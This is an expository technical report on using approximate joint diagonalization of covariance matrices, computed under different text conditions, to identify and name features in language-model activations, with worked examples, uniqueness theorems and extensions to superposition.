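# Joint Diagonalization of Activation Covariance Matrices as a Way to Find and Name Neural Network Features

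## Activations, covariance matrices and the search for a common basis

Approximate joint diagonalization finds one change of basis that makes several symmetric matrices as close to diagonal as possible. It comes from blind source separation, a branch of signal processing that recovers signals, such as voices in a room or electrical sources in the brain, from sensors that each pick up a mixture of them. "Blind" means the analyst knows neither the original signals nor how they mixed. Language models pose a similar problem because they represent many properties of a text at once and spread them over thousands of numbers. If those properties add up linearly and vary by different amounts in different kinds of text, joint diagonalization may be able to separate them.

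A language model splits its input into tokens (words or fragments of words), and at each layer it has a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token position. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, each activation has 4,096 entries. Interpretability researchers, who study what these numbers represent, often treat an activation as a sum of features. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, define a feature as a function that assigns a number to every text, for example to indicate whether it is a question or whether it is about dogs. Under the linear representation hypothesis, which their paper formalizes, each feature also has a fixed vector, which gives it a direction in activation space. The activation is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its feature's value, which changes from input to input.

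We cannot identify the directions from one large pool of activations without further assumptions. Joint diagonalization gets extra information by splitting the data into conditions, which are subsets of the inputs such as Python code, French text or one task from a benchmark. For each condition k, the analyst collects activations at one layer, subtracts their mean and computes a covariance matrix, Cₖ. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the activation's coordinates, and the entry in row i and column j measures how much coordinates i and j vary together. *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD* (Feucht, 2026) works through this calculation for network activations. With 4,096 coordinates, the matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, so a good estimate requires a lot of text.

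The analyst chooses the conditions, and signal processing has no general rule for choosing them. *A Hypothesis Testing Approach to Nonstationary Source Separation* (2021) observes that research has focused on algorithms for diagonalizing a given set of matrices, while choosing the matrices remains problem-specific and far from trivial.

### The mixing model

The model behind the method is one line long:

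x = As

Here x is the activation with its mean removed, s is the list of feature coefficients, and A is an invertible square matrix. Two assumptions go with it. A is the same in every condition, and within each condition the features are uncorrelated. The covariance matrix of s in condition k is therefore a diagonal matrix Λₖ, which lists how much each feature varies there. Substituting As for x gives

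Cₖ = E[xxᵀ] = A E[ssᵀ] Aᵀ = A Λₖ Aᵀ

where E stands for the average over inputs in condition k and ᵀ for the transpose. Every condition shares A, and only the variances in Λₖ change. *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026) derives the same structure for data from several domains, and notes that a single linear transformation then diagonalizes all the covariance matrices.

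Being uncorrelated is a weaker requirement than being independent. Independent component analysis (ICA), the better-known relative of joint diagonalization, looks for independent sources. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes its use on activations and cautions that the underlying features may not be independent. ICA also needs statistics beyond the covariance, and it fails if more than one source has a Gaussian distribution. *On the Blind Source Separation of Human Electroencephalogram by Approximate Joint Diagonalization* (Congedo, Gouy-Pailler and Jutten, 2008) explains that covariance-based methods require only zero correlation and can separate Gaussian sources, but each source must have its own pattern of change in variance (or, for signals in time, its own frequency spectrum).

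The model allows exactly as many features as the activation has coordinates, but many interpretability researchers think that networks hold far more. It also cannot detect any feature that stays constant within every condition. For example, if the conditions are languages, the feature "this text is French" has the same value throughout each language, so subtracting each language's mean removes it from every covariance matrix.

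### Two features in two conditions

A case with two coordinates and two features is small enough to check by hand. Feature 1 adds to the activation along (1, 0) and feature 2 along (1, 1), so their directions lie at 0 and 45 degrees. In condition 1 their variances are 4 and 1. In condition 2 they are 1 and 4. The formula above gives these covariance matrices:

```
A  = | 1  1 |     C₁ = | 5  1 |     C₂ = | 5  4 |
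     | 0  1 |          | 1  1 |          | 4  4 |
```

The first coordinate has variance 5 in both conditions. An analyst looking only at that coordinate would see no difference between the conditions, although each feature's variance has changed fourfold.

The inverse of A is the matrix B with rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). Multiplying C₁ by B on the left gives rows (4, 0) and (1, 1), and multiplying the result by Bᵀ on the right gives rows (4, 0) and (0, 1). The same two steps turn C₂ into rows (1, 0) and (0, 4). Both results are diagonal, with the feature variances on the diagonals. A matrix that diagonalizes every covariance matrix in a set this way is a joint diagonalizer. A feature's variance profile is the list of its variances across the conditions, here (4, 1) for feature 1 and (1, 4) for feature 2.

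In practice the analyst has C₁ and C₂ but not A. With two conditions, the analyst can find B directly by looking for vectors b that make C₁b a multiple of C₂b. For b = (1, −1), C₁b is (4, 0) and C₂b is (1, 0), a ratio of 4. For b = (0, 1), they are (1, 1) and (4, 4), a ratio of 1/4. These vectors are the rows of B, and each ratio is a feature's variance in the first condition divided by its variance in the second. Finding such vectors is called the generalized eigenvalue problem.

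Two full-rank covariance matrices always have an exact joint diagonalizer, whether or not the mixing model is true. As Ziehe, Laskov and colleagues explain in *A Fast Algorithm for Joint Diagonalization with Non-orthogonal Transformations* (2004), more than two matrices have one only if they share some common structure. A perfect fit on two conditions is therefore no evidence that the features are real, and testing them requires at least a third condition. If the two features have variances 2 and 3 in condition 3, then C₃ has rows (5, 3) and (3, 3), and B diagonalizes it as well. If C₃ is instead the identity matrix, then BC₃Bᵀ has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1), so the supposed features have a correlation of −0.71, and no other basis diagonalizes all three matrices.

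Real covariance matrices are estimated from finite samples, and the mixing model is at best an idealization, so no single matrix diagonalizes all of them exactly. The problem is therefore called approximate joint diagonalization. Ablin, Cardoso and Gramfort (2019), in *Beyond Pham's algorithm for joint diagonalization*, define this as finding a matrix B that makes all the transformed matrices as diagonal as possible, by some numerical measure of diagonality.

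### Congruence and similarity

The transformation of C into BCBᵀ is a congruence. It differs from the similarity transform BCB⁻¹, which underlies ordinary eigendecomposition and describes how the matrix of a linear map changes when the basis changes. A covariance matrix instead gives the variance of any linear readout bᵀx, which is bᵀCb. If y = Bx are the new coordinates, their covariance matrix is E[BxxᵀBᵀ] = BCBᵀ.

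The two transformations agree on every matrix only when B is orthogonal, meaning it rotates or reflects the space without stretching it. In the example, similarity with B turns C₁ into a matrix with rows (4, 4) and (1, 2), which is not diagonal or even symmetric. No similarity transform could produce the true feature variances of 4 and 1, because similarity preserves eigenvalues and those of C₁ are about 5.24 and 0.76.

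Congruence allows much more freedom, too much to determine a basis from a single covariance matrix. The eigenvectors of C₁ diagonalize it by congruence, but so do B and infinitely many other matrices. Covariance matrices from further conditions narrow the choice. If no two features have proportional variance profiles across the conditions, the basis is unique up to the sign, scale and order of the features.

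### Reading directions and writing directions

A and B describe the same features. Each column of A is a writing direction, the vector that one unit of a feature adds to the activation. Each row of B is a reading direction, the weights that recover a feature's coefficient from the activation. In the example, feature 1 has writing direction (1, 0) and reading direction (1, −1). The second coordinate contains feature 2 and none of feature 1. The readout still gives it a weight as large as the first coordinate's, because subtracting it removes feature 2 from the first coordinate.

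Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, use the same geometry to warn neuroscientists about misreading classifier weights. One channel records a brain signal plus a strong distractor such as the heartbeat, and a second channel records only the distractor. The best classifier gives the two channels weights of equal size. A surgeon who read those weights as a map of where the signal originates could cut in the wrong place. For linear models, multiplying a reading direction by the covariance matrix fixes the problem by giving its writing direction, up to scale. In the example, C₁ times (1, −1) is (4, 0).

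Garg and colleagues draw the same distinction for language models and prove that a feature's reading and writing directions can be almost perpendicular to each other. Accurate readout requires each feature's reading direction to be nearly perpendicular to the writing directions of the other features. They apply this result to sparse autoencoders, which are trained dictionaries that rebuild each activation from a few of many learned directions. Researchers had disagreed about whether the encoder weights or the decoder weights hold a feature's "true" direction. On their account, the encoder weights hold the reading direction and the decoder weights hold the writing direction.

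Reading and writing directions also differ in experiments. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) built a continuous family of directions for truthfulness and for sentiment in three language models. The directions ranged from a discriminant that corrects for covariance, which is a reading direction, to the plain difference between the mean activations of the two classes, which is a writing direction. They measured how well each direction detected the concept, and how strongly adding it to the activation changed the model's behaviour at a fixed side effect on neutral text. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, steering favoured directions closer to the mean difference than detection did. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports a similar pattern for images. Its results on Waterbirds, a dataset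 in which the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird, improve steadily as the direction moves from the reading end to the writing end.

Joint diagonalization gives both sets of directions, because inverting B gives A. Anyone who reports a feature found this way should say which set its direction comes from.

### Principal component analysis and whitening

The usual way to find a basis for activations is principal component analysis (PCA), which takes the eigenvectors of one covariance matrix and ranks them by variance. These eigenvectors are always perpendicular. With several conditions, the obvious approach is to pool the data and apply PCA to the average matrix. In the example, the average matrix has rows (5, 2.5) and (2.5, 2.5), and its principal directions lie at about 32 and 122 degrees. The features' write directions are at 0 and 45 degrees and their read directions are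 at 135 and 90 degrees, so PCA finds none of the four.

| Basis | Directions | Correlation of the two coefficients, condition 1 | Correlation of the two coefficients, condition 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True writing directions | 0° and 45° | 0 | 0 |
| PCA of condition 1 | 13° and 103° | 0 | 0.86 |
| PCA of condition 2 | 41° and 131° | −0.68 | 0 |
| PCA of the average | 32° and 122° | −0.56 | 0.56 |

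In the last row, pooling hides the correlation between the two principal components, which has opposite signs in the two conditions and cancels when averaged. The 32-degree direction is a blend of two features, one of which gained variance while the other lost it. Its share of the variance is similar in both conditions (80 percent in condition 1 and 92 percent in condition 2), so an analyst could easily mistake it for a single shared feature.

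Researchers still use pooled PCA. In *DecodeShare*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected hidden states from several tasks while language models generated answers, subtracted each task's mean, ran PCA on the pooled states and kept the components that explained at least a set share of the variance in every task. Removing the span of those components damaged the models' decisions far more than removing control subspaces did. The toy example would undermine an attempt to name each axis, but not this finding, because a subspace is the same whichever axes span it.

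Whitening is an intermediate step between PCA and joint diagonalization. A whitening matrix W changes coordinates so that a chosen covariance matrix C becomes the identity (WCWᵀ = I), so every coordinate has variance 1 and no two are correlated. Feucht points out that several interpretability methods for editing facts or erasing concepts include this kind of step. W is not unique, because applying any rotation after it still gives the identity.

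Under the mixing model, whitening the average covariance matrix makes the features' writing directions perpendicular. In the example, the angle between them changes from 45 to 90 degrees. Only a rotation is still unknown, and the separate conditions determine it. After whitening, C₁ and C₂ have the same eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4 in condition 1 and 0.4 and 1.6 in condition 2. *Large-Sample Properties of Non-Stationary Source Separation for Gaussian Signals* (2022) analyses an estimator that first whitens by the average, then searches for one orthogonal matrix that diagonalizes every whitened block.

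### Origins of the method

Two fields developed joint diagonalization independently. In statistics, Flury introduced common principal components in 1984 for populations that share principal directions but differ in their variances. In *Asymptotic Theory for Common Principal Component Analysis*, Flury (1986) formally states the model, in which one orthogonal matrix diagonalizes every group's covariance matrix. This model is stricter than the mixing model because it requires orthogonality. The example doesn't satisfy it, since the eigenvectors of its two covariance matrices are at different angles.

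Cardoso and Souloumiac (1993) used joint diagonalization for ICA in signal processing. They diagonalized matrices of cumulants of higher order than the covariance. Belouchrani, Abed-Meraim and colleagues (1997), in *A blind source separation technique using second-order statistics*, instead used correlations between the signals and time-delayed copies of them. Pham and Cardoso (2001), in *Blind separation of instantaneous mixtures of nonstationary sources*, considered sources whose power changes over time and derived a joint diagonalization procedure from maximum likelihood. Their procedure diagonalizes ordinary covariance matrices from different stretches of time, and the proposal for neural networks derives directly from it.

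Sources can also be separated without using time. In their review of brain recordings, Congedo and colleagues note that this works if the sources' energy differs between experimental conditions. The method in this report does the same, with activations in place of the recordings and kinds of text in place of the experimental conditions.

No published study appears to have used the full method to find features in a language model's activations. The closest use in deep learning is in *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (Chen and Seghouane, 2026), which built Flury's orthogonal version of the method into image classifiers so that the networks would learn a common basis for several visual styles and perform better on a style absent from their training data. Chen and Seghouane measured classification accuracy and the computation required, and did not aim to interpret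 individual directions.

### Two questions and three views

The first question is whether joint diagonalization, applied to activations from different data conditions, recovers interpretable features that the conditions share. The second is what someone claims by naming such a feature. If a matrix B jointly diagonalizes the covariance matrices, it still does so after its rows are reordered, rescaled or flipped in sign. "Feature 7 is high" therefore has no definite meaning without a convention for the order, scale and sign of the rows.

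On the first question, the algebra above supports the method. If the mixing model holds and the variance profiles differ enough, the data determine the basis without labels or an assumption of sparsity. One objection is that the mixing model may not hold. A network may have many more features than its activations have coordinates, and features such as "is about Paris" and "is about France" will tend to occur together in natural text. B would then return blends of features. Another objection is that even a correct basis may not be relevant, because a covariance matrix describes how activations vary but not which of that variation the later layers use.

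These views lead to different expectations. If the case for the method is right, a basis estimated from some conditions should also diagonalize the covariance matrix of a condition left out of the estimate. If features are too many or too correlated, that matrix should still have large off-diagonal entries in the estimated basis. If activation statistics are a poor guide to what the network uses, the basis could pass this test, but altering a feature along its writing direction could still barely change the model's output.

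## The case that varied conditions determine the basis

In *Sensitivity Analysis for the Problem of Matrix Joint Diagonalization* (2008), Bijan Afsari proved exactly when covariance matrices that fit the mixing model determine the basis. The theorem is the strongest argument for the method because it holds regardless of the angles between the features.

### The uniqueness theorem

Write λⱼ for the variance profile of feature j. Afsari's modulus of uniqueness, ρ, is the largest absolute cosine between the profiles of two features:

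ρ = max |λᵢ · λⱼ| / (‖λᵢ‖ ‖λⱼ‖), over all pairs i ≠ j

The joint diagonalizer is unique up to changes of sign, scale and order exactly when ρ is below 1 (Afsari, Theorem 2.3). Those changes always leave a diagonal matrix diagonal.

Variances are never negative, so the cosine lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 if the two features never vary in the same condition and 1 if one profile is a multiple of the other. In the earlier example, the profiles are (4, 1) and (1, 4). Their dot product is 8 and each has squared length 17, so ρ is 8/17, or about 0.47. This is below 1, so the basis is unique.

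The theorem applies to exact covariance matrices, for which a value of 0.99 determines the basis as fully as 0.47 does. When the matrices are estimated, a value close to 1 magnifies the estimation errors.

### The proof for two features

Suppose B is a joint diagonalizer, and let M = BA. Because Cₖ = AΛₖAᵀ, the matrix BCₖBᵀ equals MΛₖMᵀ. The proof therefore has to show which matrices M make MΛₖMᵀ diagonal for every k. If M can only rescale, flip and reorder the features, then B recovers them up to those changes.

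Let M have rows (t, u) and (v, w). The off-diagonal entry of MΛₖMᵀ is tv times the variance of feature 1 plus uw times the variance of feature 2, and it must be zero in every condition. Writing p for tv and q for uw, the example gives one equation per condition:

```
condition 1:   4p +  q = 0
condition 2:    p + 4q = 0
```

The first equation gives q = −4p, and substituting this into the second gives −15p = 0. Both p and q are therefore zero, so tv = 0 and uw = 0. Since tv = 0, either v or t must be zero. If v is zero, w cannot be, because M is invertible, so u is zero and M only rescales the features. If t is zero, u cannot be, for the same reason, so w is zero and M swaps the features as well as rescaling them.

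Shen and Kleinsteuber use this argument in *A Block-Jacobi Algorithm for Non-Symmetric Joint Diagonalization of Matrices* for a more general problem, in which different matrices multiply each Cₖ from the left and right. The two equations have only the zero solution if the table of variances has rank 2, meaning that the profiles are not proportional.

### The rotation that proportional profiles leave free

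Now suppose the variances in condition 2 are 8 and 2. The profiles become (4, 8) and (1, 2), the modulus is 1, and the equations are 4p + q = 0 and 8p + 2q = 0. The second equation is twice the first, so any p satisfies both as long as q = −4p.

These extra solutions are rotations. Rescaling both features to have variance 1 in condition 1 gives each variance 2 in condition 2, and the two covariance matrices become the identity and twice the identity. Rotating the coordinates by any angle changes neither matrix. In the original coordinates, C₂ is twice C₁, so it adds no information about the basis.

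A rotation of 45 degrees, for example, gives the reading directions (1, −3) and (1, 1) in place of the true (1, −1) and (0, 1). The first reads feature 1 minus twice feature 2, and the second feature 1 plus twice feature 2. Both readouts have variance 8 in condition 1 and 16 in condition 2, and they are uncorrelated in both conditions. An analyst therefore could not tell from the covariance matrices that the readouts are blends.

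### More than two features

For larger problems, Shen and Kleinsteuber turn the question into one about eigenvectors. Multiplying Cₖ by the inverse of C₁ gives

CₖC₁⁻¹ = AΛₖΛ₁⁻¹A⁻¹

The matrix CₖC₁⁻¹ is a similarity transform of a diagonal matrix, so the writing directions are its eigenvectors. Each eigenvalue is a feature's variance in condition k divided by its variance in condition 1. Any other joint diagonalizer must also supply eigenvectors of these matrices, so it can blend two features only if their ratios agree in every condition, which happens only if their variance profiles are proportional.

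Uniqueness fails only for features whose profiles are proportional to each other. If features 3 and 7 have proportional profiles and no other pair does, the data still determine every other feature. They also determine the plane spanned by the writing directions of features 3 and 7, but not the two directions within it. This resembles independent subspace analysis, an approach to brain recordings described by Congedo and colleagues, which separates groups of components without separating the members of each group.

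A feature that varies equally in every condition has a flat profile, such as (3, 3, 3). All flat profiles are proportional, so joint diagonalization cannot separate two such features, however different their meanings. For example, a feature that tracks sentence boundaries and another that tracks negation might each vary equally across news, fiction and legal text. The features shared most evenly across conditions are therefore the hardest to tell apart, and separating them requires a condition in which the ratio of their variances is different.

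Adding conditions never destroys uniqueness, because profiles that already differ still differ when they gain more entries. But the modulus can rise, as in the example, where adding a third condition with variances 2 and 3 raises it from 0.47 to 0.60.

The argument also survives some departures from the mixing model. Suppose each activation contains noise whose covariance matrix, N, is the same in two conditions. Neither covariance matrix then has the form AΛAᵀ, but their difference does, because N cancels:

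(C₁ + N) − (C₂ + N) = A(Λ₁ − Λ₂)Aᵀ

*Robustifying Independent Component Analysis by Adjusting for Group-Wise Stationary Noise* (2018) applies this idea to grouped data whose noise may differ between groups but is stationary within each. A unique answer again depends on pairs of signals, whose variances must change independently of each other within groups. An analyst of language models could use the same method if some background variation were constant across, say, all the programming languages in a sample.

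### One covariance matrix and two

With only one condition, each variance profile is a single number. Any two numbers are proportional, so the modulus is always 1 and the basis is never unique. PCA finds a unique basis from one matrix only because it requires the directions to be perpendicular, and only when the eigenvalues are distinct.

Two conditions are usually enough to determine the basis. The generalized eigenvalue problem introduced earlier gives one ratio of variances for each feature (4 and 1/4 in the example). If the ratios all differ, each feature's reading direction is unique up to scale. Two ratios are equal exactly when the two features' profiles are proportional, which has probability zero if the variances are drawn at random from continuous distributions.

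*On the usage of joint diagonalization in multivariate statistics* (Nordhausen and Ruiz-Gazen, 2021) describes an equivalent procedure, which whitens the data with one matrix and then applies PCA to the other. If the eigenvalues are distinct, the result does not depend on the data's original coordinates, except for signs. An invertible linear change of coordinates in the activation space, such as doubling one entry of every activation vector, can completely change the components that ordinary PCA finds, but joint diagonalization still reads out the same features.

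Parra and Sajda (2003), in *Blind Source Separation via Generalized Eigenvalue Decomposition*, show that the same two-matrix calculation covers several kinds of source separation. Only the second matrix differs, depending on whether the sources are non-Gaussian, change over time or are correlated with their own past. They warn that the two matrices only just determine the answer, so it is sensitive to estimation errors.

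### Gaussian features and changing variance

ICA uses the shape of each source's distribution to identify the sources. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) explains why this fails for Gaussian sources. If several independent Gaussian sources all have variance 1, any rotation of them gives another set of independent Gaussian sources with variance 1. The distribution of the data is the same, so no statistic of any order can reveal the original axes.

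This symmetry disappears when the features' variances change by different factors between conditions, because a rotation that leaves the activations white in condition 1 will then generally produce correlations in condition 2. Those correlations appear in the covariance matrices whatever the shape of the distributions, so the uniqueness theorem applies unchanged to Gaussian features.

*Independent Vector Analysis* (2013) gives a single condition for separating sources that covers both their variance profiles and their distributions. Each source's samples need not be independent or identically distributed, and separation is impossible only if two sources are both Gaussian and have proportional covariance matrices across the samples. When the samples are independent, these matrices are diagonal and list a source's variance at each sample, so they correspond to variance profiles. If the variances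 never change, all the matrices are proportional and the condition reduces to the rule that at most one source may be Gaussian. Two features can therefore be told apart in principle if their profiles are not proportional or if at least one of them is non-Gaussian, but joint diagonalization of covariance matrices can use only the profiles.

The usual contrast, in which ICA fails on Gaussian features and joint diagonalization succeeds, needs a qualification when ICA runs on pooled data. A feature that is Gaussian in every condition, with a different variance in each, isn't Gaussian once the conditions are pooled. Its distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Kurtosis, the average fourth power divided by the squared variance, measures this and is 3 for a Gaussian. If the example's two features are Gaussian within each condition and the analyst pools equal amounts of both conditions,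 each feature has kurtosis 4.08. After whitening, the kurtosis of a direction at angle θ from feature 1 is

3(1 + 0.36 cos² 2θ)

The kurtosis of the pooled data is largest along the two features and falls to 3 halfway between them. An ICA algorithm that searches for high kurtosis would therefore find the right basis, even though the pooled features aren't independent (when one has high variance, the other has low variance). It would fail on either condition alone, and on the pooled data if the variances didn't change.

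Joint diagonalization has an advantage on such data because it gets the same information from second moments, using the condition labels. Even the labels may be unnecessary. *Blind separation of non-stationary and non-Gaussian independent sources* fits a mixture of Gaussians to unlabelled data, and one of its two separation methods jointly diagonalizes the mixture's covariance matrices. For activations, an algorithm could similarly find the conditions instead of a person choosing them by hand.

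Forré proves that ICA can identify sources even under added Gaussian noise with an arbitrary covariance matrix, as long as no source contains an independent Gaussian part. How well ICA's assumptions suit language models is an empirical question, which a later section covers.

### Other forms of the result

The proof applies to any matrices that share A, not only covariances from different kinds of text. *A randomized algorithm for simultaneously diagonalizing symmetric matrices by congruence* (2024) lists several alternatives, including the time-delayed covariances mentioned earlier and matrices computed at different frequencies. For the frequency version, Pham (2000) showed that separation works if no two sources have proportional spectral densities, which describe how a signal's power is spread over frequencies. This is the same requirement as before, with frequencies in place of conditions.

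Kleinsteuber and Shen (2013), in *Uniqueness Analysis of Non-Unitary Matrix Joint Diagonalization*, unified these cases in a general uniqueness result that covers changing variance, correlation over time, non-Gaussian distributions and non-circularity, a property specific to complex-valued signals. *A study of identifibility for blind source separation via non-orthogonal joint diagonalization* (2008), from the same year as Afsari's theorem, also proved that joint diagonalization without an orthogonality assumption has an essentially unique answer.

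*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) reviews proofs that changing variance can also identify the sources behind some nonlinear mixtures, provided the changes are strong enough. It notes that such changes are prominent in brain recordings, natural video and financial data. This supports the assumption of changing variance in general, but someone would have to measure whether it holds for activations.

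### Concept extraction as an identifiability problem

Interpretability researchers have begun to ask the same question about their own methods. In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) treat concepts as hidden variables that generate the activations, and ask when two different sets of concepts could generate the same data. They note that sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn very different features depending on the random seed. If an analyst then alters nominally the same concept in two of these autoencoders, the activations change in different ways.

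Their main theorem is that the data identify the concepts if the only transformations allowed by both the assumed type of mixing and the assumptions about the concepts' distribution are harmless ones, such as relabelling and rescaling. In ICA, linear mixing allows every invertible linear map. Assuming that the sources are independent with unit variance narrows these to rotations and reflections, which keep Gaussian sources independent with unit variance. Assuming also that at most one source is Gaussian leaves only relabelling and sign changes.

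Joint diagonalization follows the same pattern but uses a second condition instead of the restriction on Gaussian sources. Requiring the features to be uncorrelated with unit variance in condition 1 again narrows the invertible maps to rotations and reflections. Requiring them to be uncorrelated in condition 2 as well then leaves only relabelling and sign changes, if no two features have proportional variance profiles.

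Squires and Ravikumar also derive a guarantee for dictionary learning, the classical relative of sparse autoencoders. If at most s concepts are active at once, and every set of 2s writing directions is linearly independent, then the dictionary is unique up to order and scale. This result allows more concepts than coordinates, which the square mixing model rules out. However, it requires both strict sparsity and linear independence, and standard sparse autoencoders do not enforce the latter. Joint diagonalization does not require either condition, and its own condition is easier to check because the analyst can compute the modulus from the estimated variances.

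### Why the model needs a third condition

A low modulus is reassuring only if the covariance matrices share a mixing matrix. Two conditions are not enough to establish this, because any two positive definite matrices have an exact joint diagonalizer. Whitening with the first matrix turns it into the identity, and a rotation can then always diagonalize the second while leaving the identity unchanged.

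This construction never uses the mixing model. It would return exactly d "features" from d-dimensional activations even if the network had ten times as many, or combined them nonlinearly. These would usually be unique, because their ratios of variances between the two conditions would usually differ. So with two conditions, neither a perfect fit nor a modulus below 1 is evidence for the model.

Counting shows where evidence can begin. A symmetric d × d matrix has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries, so K conditions supply K times that many numbers. The model has d² entries in A and Kd variances to explain them with. Since rescaling a feature changes nothing observable, d of these unknowns drop out. The difference between the numbers supplied and the remaining unknowns is

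Kd(d + 1)/2 − (d² − d + Kd) = (K/2 − 1)(d² − d)

For the 4,096 coordinates of Llama 3.1 8B, the count is as follows.

| Conditions | Numbers in the covariance matrices | Unknowns in the model | Surplus constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,390,656 | 16,777,216 | −8,386,560 |
| 2 | 16,781,312 | 16,781,312 | 0 |
| 3 | 25,171,968 | 16,785,408 | 8,386,560 |
| 10 | 83,906,560 | 16,814,080 | 67,092,480 |

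With one condition, the unknowns outnumber the covariance entries by exactly the number of free parameters in a rotation of 4,096-dimensional space. With two conditions, the counts are equal. Each condition from the third on adds about 8.4 million off-diagonal entries that the model predicts to be zero, and any of these predictions could be wrong.

An analyst can check whether a third condition fits the model without computing a basis. Nordhausen and Ruiz-Gazen cite the rule that a single perpendicular basis can diagonalize a set of symmetric matrices exactly when every pair commutes, meaning that their product is the same in either order. After whitening with C₁, this rule implies that three conditions fit the model exactly only if the product C₂C₁⁻¹C₃ is symmetric. In the example, a third condition with feature variances 2 and 3 gives a symmetric product with rows (12.5, 12) and (12, 12).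 If C₃ is the identity instead, the rows are (0.25, 3.75) and (0, 4), so the product is not symmetric and the model fails. With real data the product is never exactly symmetric, so the analyst must judge whether the asymmetry is larger than sampling error would produce.

Fitting the conditions in pairs shows the same failure. When C₃ is the identity, conditions 1 and 2 give reading directions at 135 and 90 degrees, conditions 1 and 3 give 13 and 103 degrees, and conditions 2 and 3 give 41 and 131 degrees. Each pair fits perfectly, but the three bases differ. If the mixing model held and no profiles were proportional in any pair of conditions, all three bases would be the same.

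To test the model, the third condition must also have a covariance matrix that is not a combination of C₁ and C₂. If the analyst builds the condition by pooling activations from the first two, after subtracting each condition's mean, its covariance matrix is a weighted average of C₁ and C₂. Any B that diagonalizes those two also diagonalizes their average, so all the surplus constraints hold automatically. JavaScript might be nearly as uninformative after Python and French, if its covariance matrix is close to Python's. A condition whose covariance matrix is far from every combination of C₁ and C₂, perhaps chess notation or poetry, would be a better test.

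## The objection that there are too many features, or too much correlation

Afsari's theorem assumes that a layer has no more features than activation coordinates, and that the features are uncorrelated within each condition. Interpretability researchers have reasons to doubt both assumptions, and also to doubt that every feature keeps one fixed direction. More general versions of the method can relax each of these assumptions, but they need more data or give a less specific answer.

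### More features than dimensions

In superposition, a model represents more features than its activation space has dimensions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why a model might need this with the example of predicting the word "burglary" after a description of a muddy footprint and a broken window. The model has to combine both clues in one activation. Any single text contains only a few of the clues the model might need, so the directions that represent the clues can overlap without much interference. Garg and colleagues prove that if few features are active at once, the number of features a layer can store in a form the next layer can easily read grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

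If n features share d dimensions and n is larger than d, the matrix A has more columns than rows. It has no inverse, so no square B can separate the features. To see what joint diagonalization returns instead, take the earlier features at 0 and 45 degrees and add a third at 90 degrees, along (0, 1). Let their variances be 4, 1 and 1 in condition 1, and 1, 4 and 1 in condition 2:

```
C₁ = | 5  1 |     C₂ = | 5  4 |
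     | 1  2 |          | 4  5 |
```

These matrices have an exact joint diagonalizer, as any two covariance matrices do. Its writing directions lie at about −10 and 50 degrees, so they match none of the three features. The modulus of uniqueness is 0.67, and the analyst sees a perfect, unique fit with two features.

A third condition can show that a basis is wrong without identifying the cause. In the earlier example, the basis from the first two conditions failed when C₃ was the identity matrix. A third feature along (0, 1) that varies only in condition 3 would explain all three matrices exactly, but so would one at any other angle between 90 and 135 degrees. Two dimensions are too few to determine three features, however many conditions there are.

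### The covariance matrices as a tensor

In larger spaces, covariance matrices can determine more features than there are dimensions. If aᵣ is the writing direction of feature r and λₖᵣ is its variance in condition k, the mixing model becomes a sum over features:

Cₖ = Σᵣ λₖᵣ aᵣaᵣᵀ

Stacking the K covariance matrices gives a d × d × K tensor. Each feature contributes one term to it, the outer product of its writing direction with itself and with its variance profile. The features are uniquely determined if the tensor splits into n such terms in only one way. Domanov and De Lathauwer (2014), in *Generic uniqueness conditions for the canonical polyadic decomposition and INDSCAL*, note that researchers already use this kind of decomposition in ICA when there are more sources than sensors.

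The best-known guarantee is Kruskal's theorem. The Kruskal rank of a matrix is the largest number κ for which every set of κ columns is linearly independent. Let V be the matrix whose columns are the variance profiles. The split is unique if

n ≤ κ(A) + κ(V)/2 − 1

When n equals d and A is invertible, κ(A) is d and the condition reduces to κ(V) ≥ 2, which is Afsari's condition that no two profiles are proportional.

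When n exceeds d, κ(A) is typically d, and κ(V) is typically the smaller of n and K. With at least as many conditions as features, the inequality becomes n ≤ d + n/2 − 1, or n ≤ 2d − 2. For the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, the limit is 8,190 features, and reaching it requires 8,190 conditions. With fewer conditions than features, the limit is d + K/2 − 1, so every two additional conditions raise it by one feature.

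Kruskal's condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. Domanov and De Lathauwer prove that if K is at least n and d is at least 4, almost every choice of directions and profiles gives a unique decomposition for up to d(d − 1)/2 features, which is 8,386,560 for Llama's 4,096 dimensions. They also give bounds for smaller K. With 8 dimensions and 20 conditions, for example, Kruskal's condition guarantees uniqueness for up to 14 features, while their bound allows 21.

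Two results from algebraic geometry cover many more features when there are few conditions. Massarenti and Mella (2022), in *Bronowski's conjecture and the identifiability of projective varieties*, prove that if sums of n + 1 terms fill as many dimensions as their free parameters would suggest, then, under mild technical assumptions, a typical sum of n terms splits in only one way. *Secant varieties of Segre-Veronese varieties* (2025) cites a theorem by Abo and Brambilla that establishes the required dimension for symmetric tensors of this kind with up to K(d − K + 2)/2 terms. Neither paper discusses activations, but together they imply that K conditions typically determine almost that many features.

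| Conditions | Kruskal's condition | Domanov and De Lathauwer | Dimension count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,096 | 4,096 | about 6,100 |
| 10 | 4,100 | 4,103 | about 20,400 |
| 100 | 4,145 | 4,193 | about 200,000 |
| 1,000 | 4,595 | 5,093 | about 1.5 million |

The table gives the largest number of features that each result covers for 4,096 dimensions. The last column shows that ten conditions could be enough to determine five times as many features as there are dimensions. In principle, then, covariance matrices can identify features even when they are in superposition.

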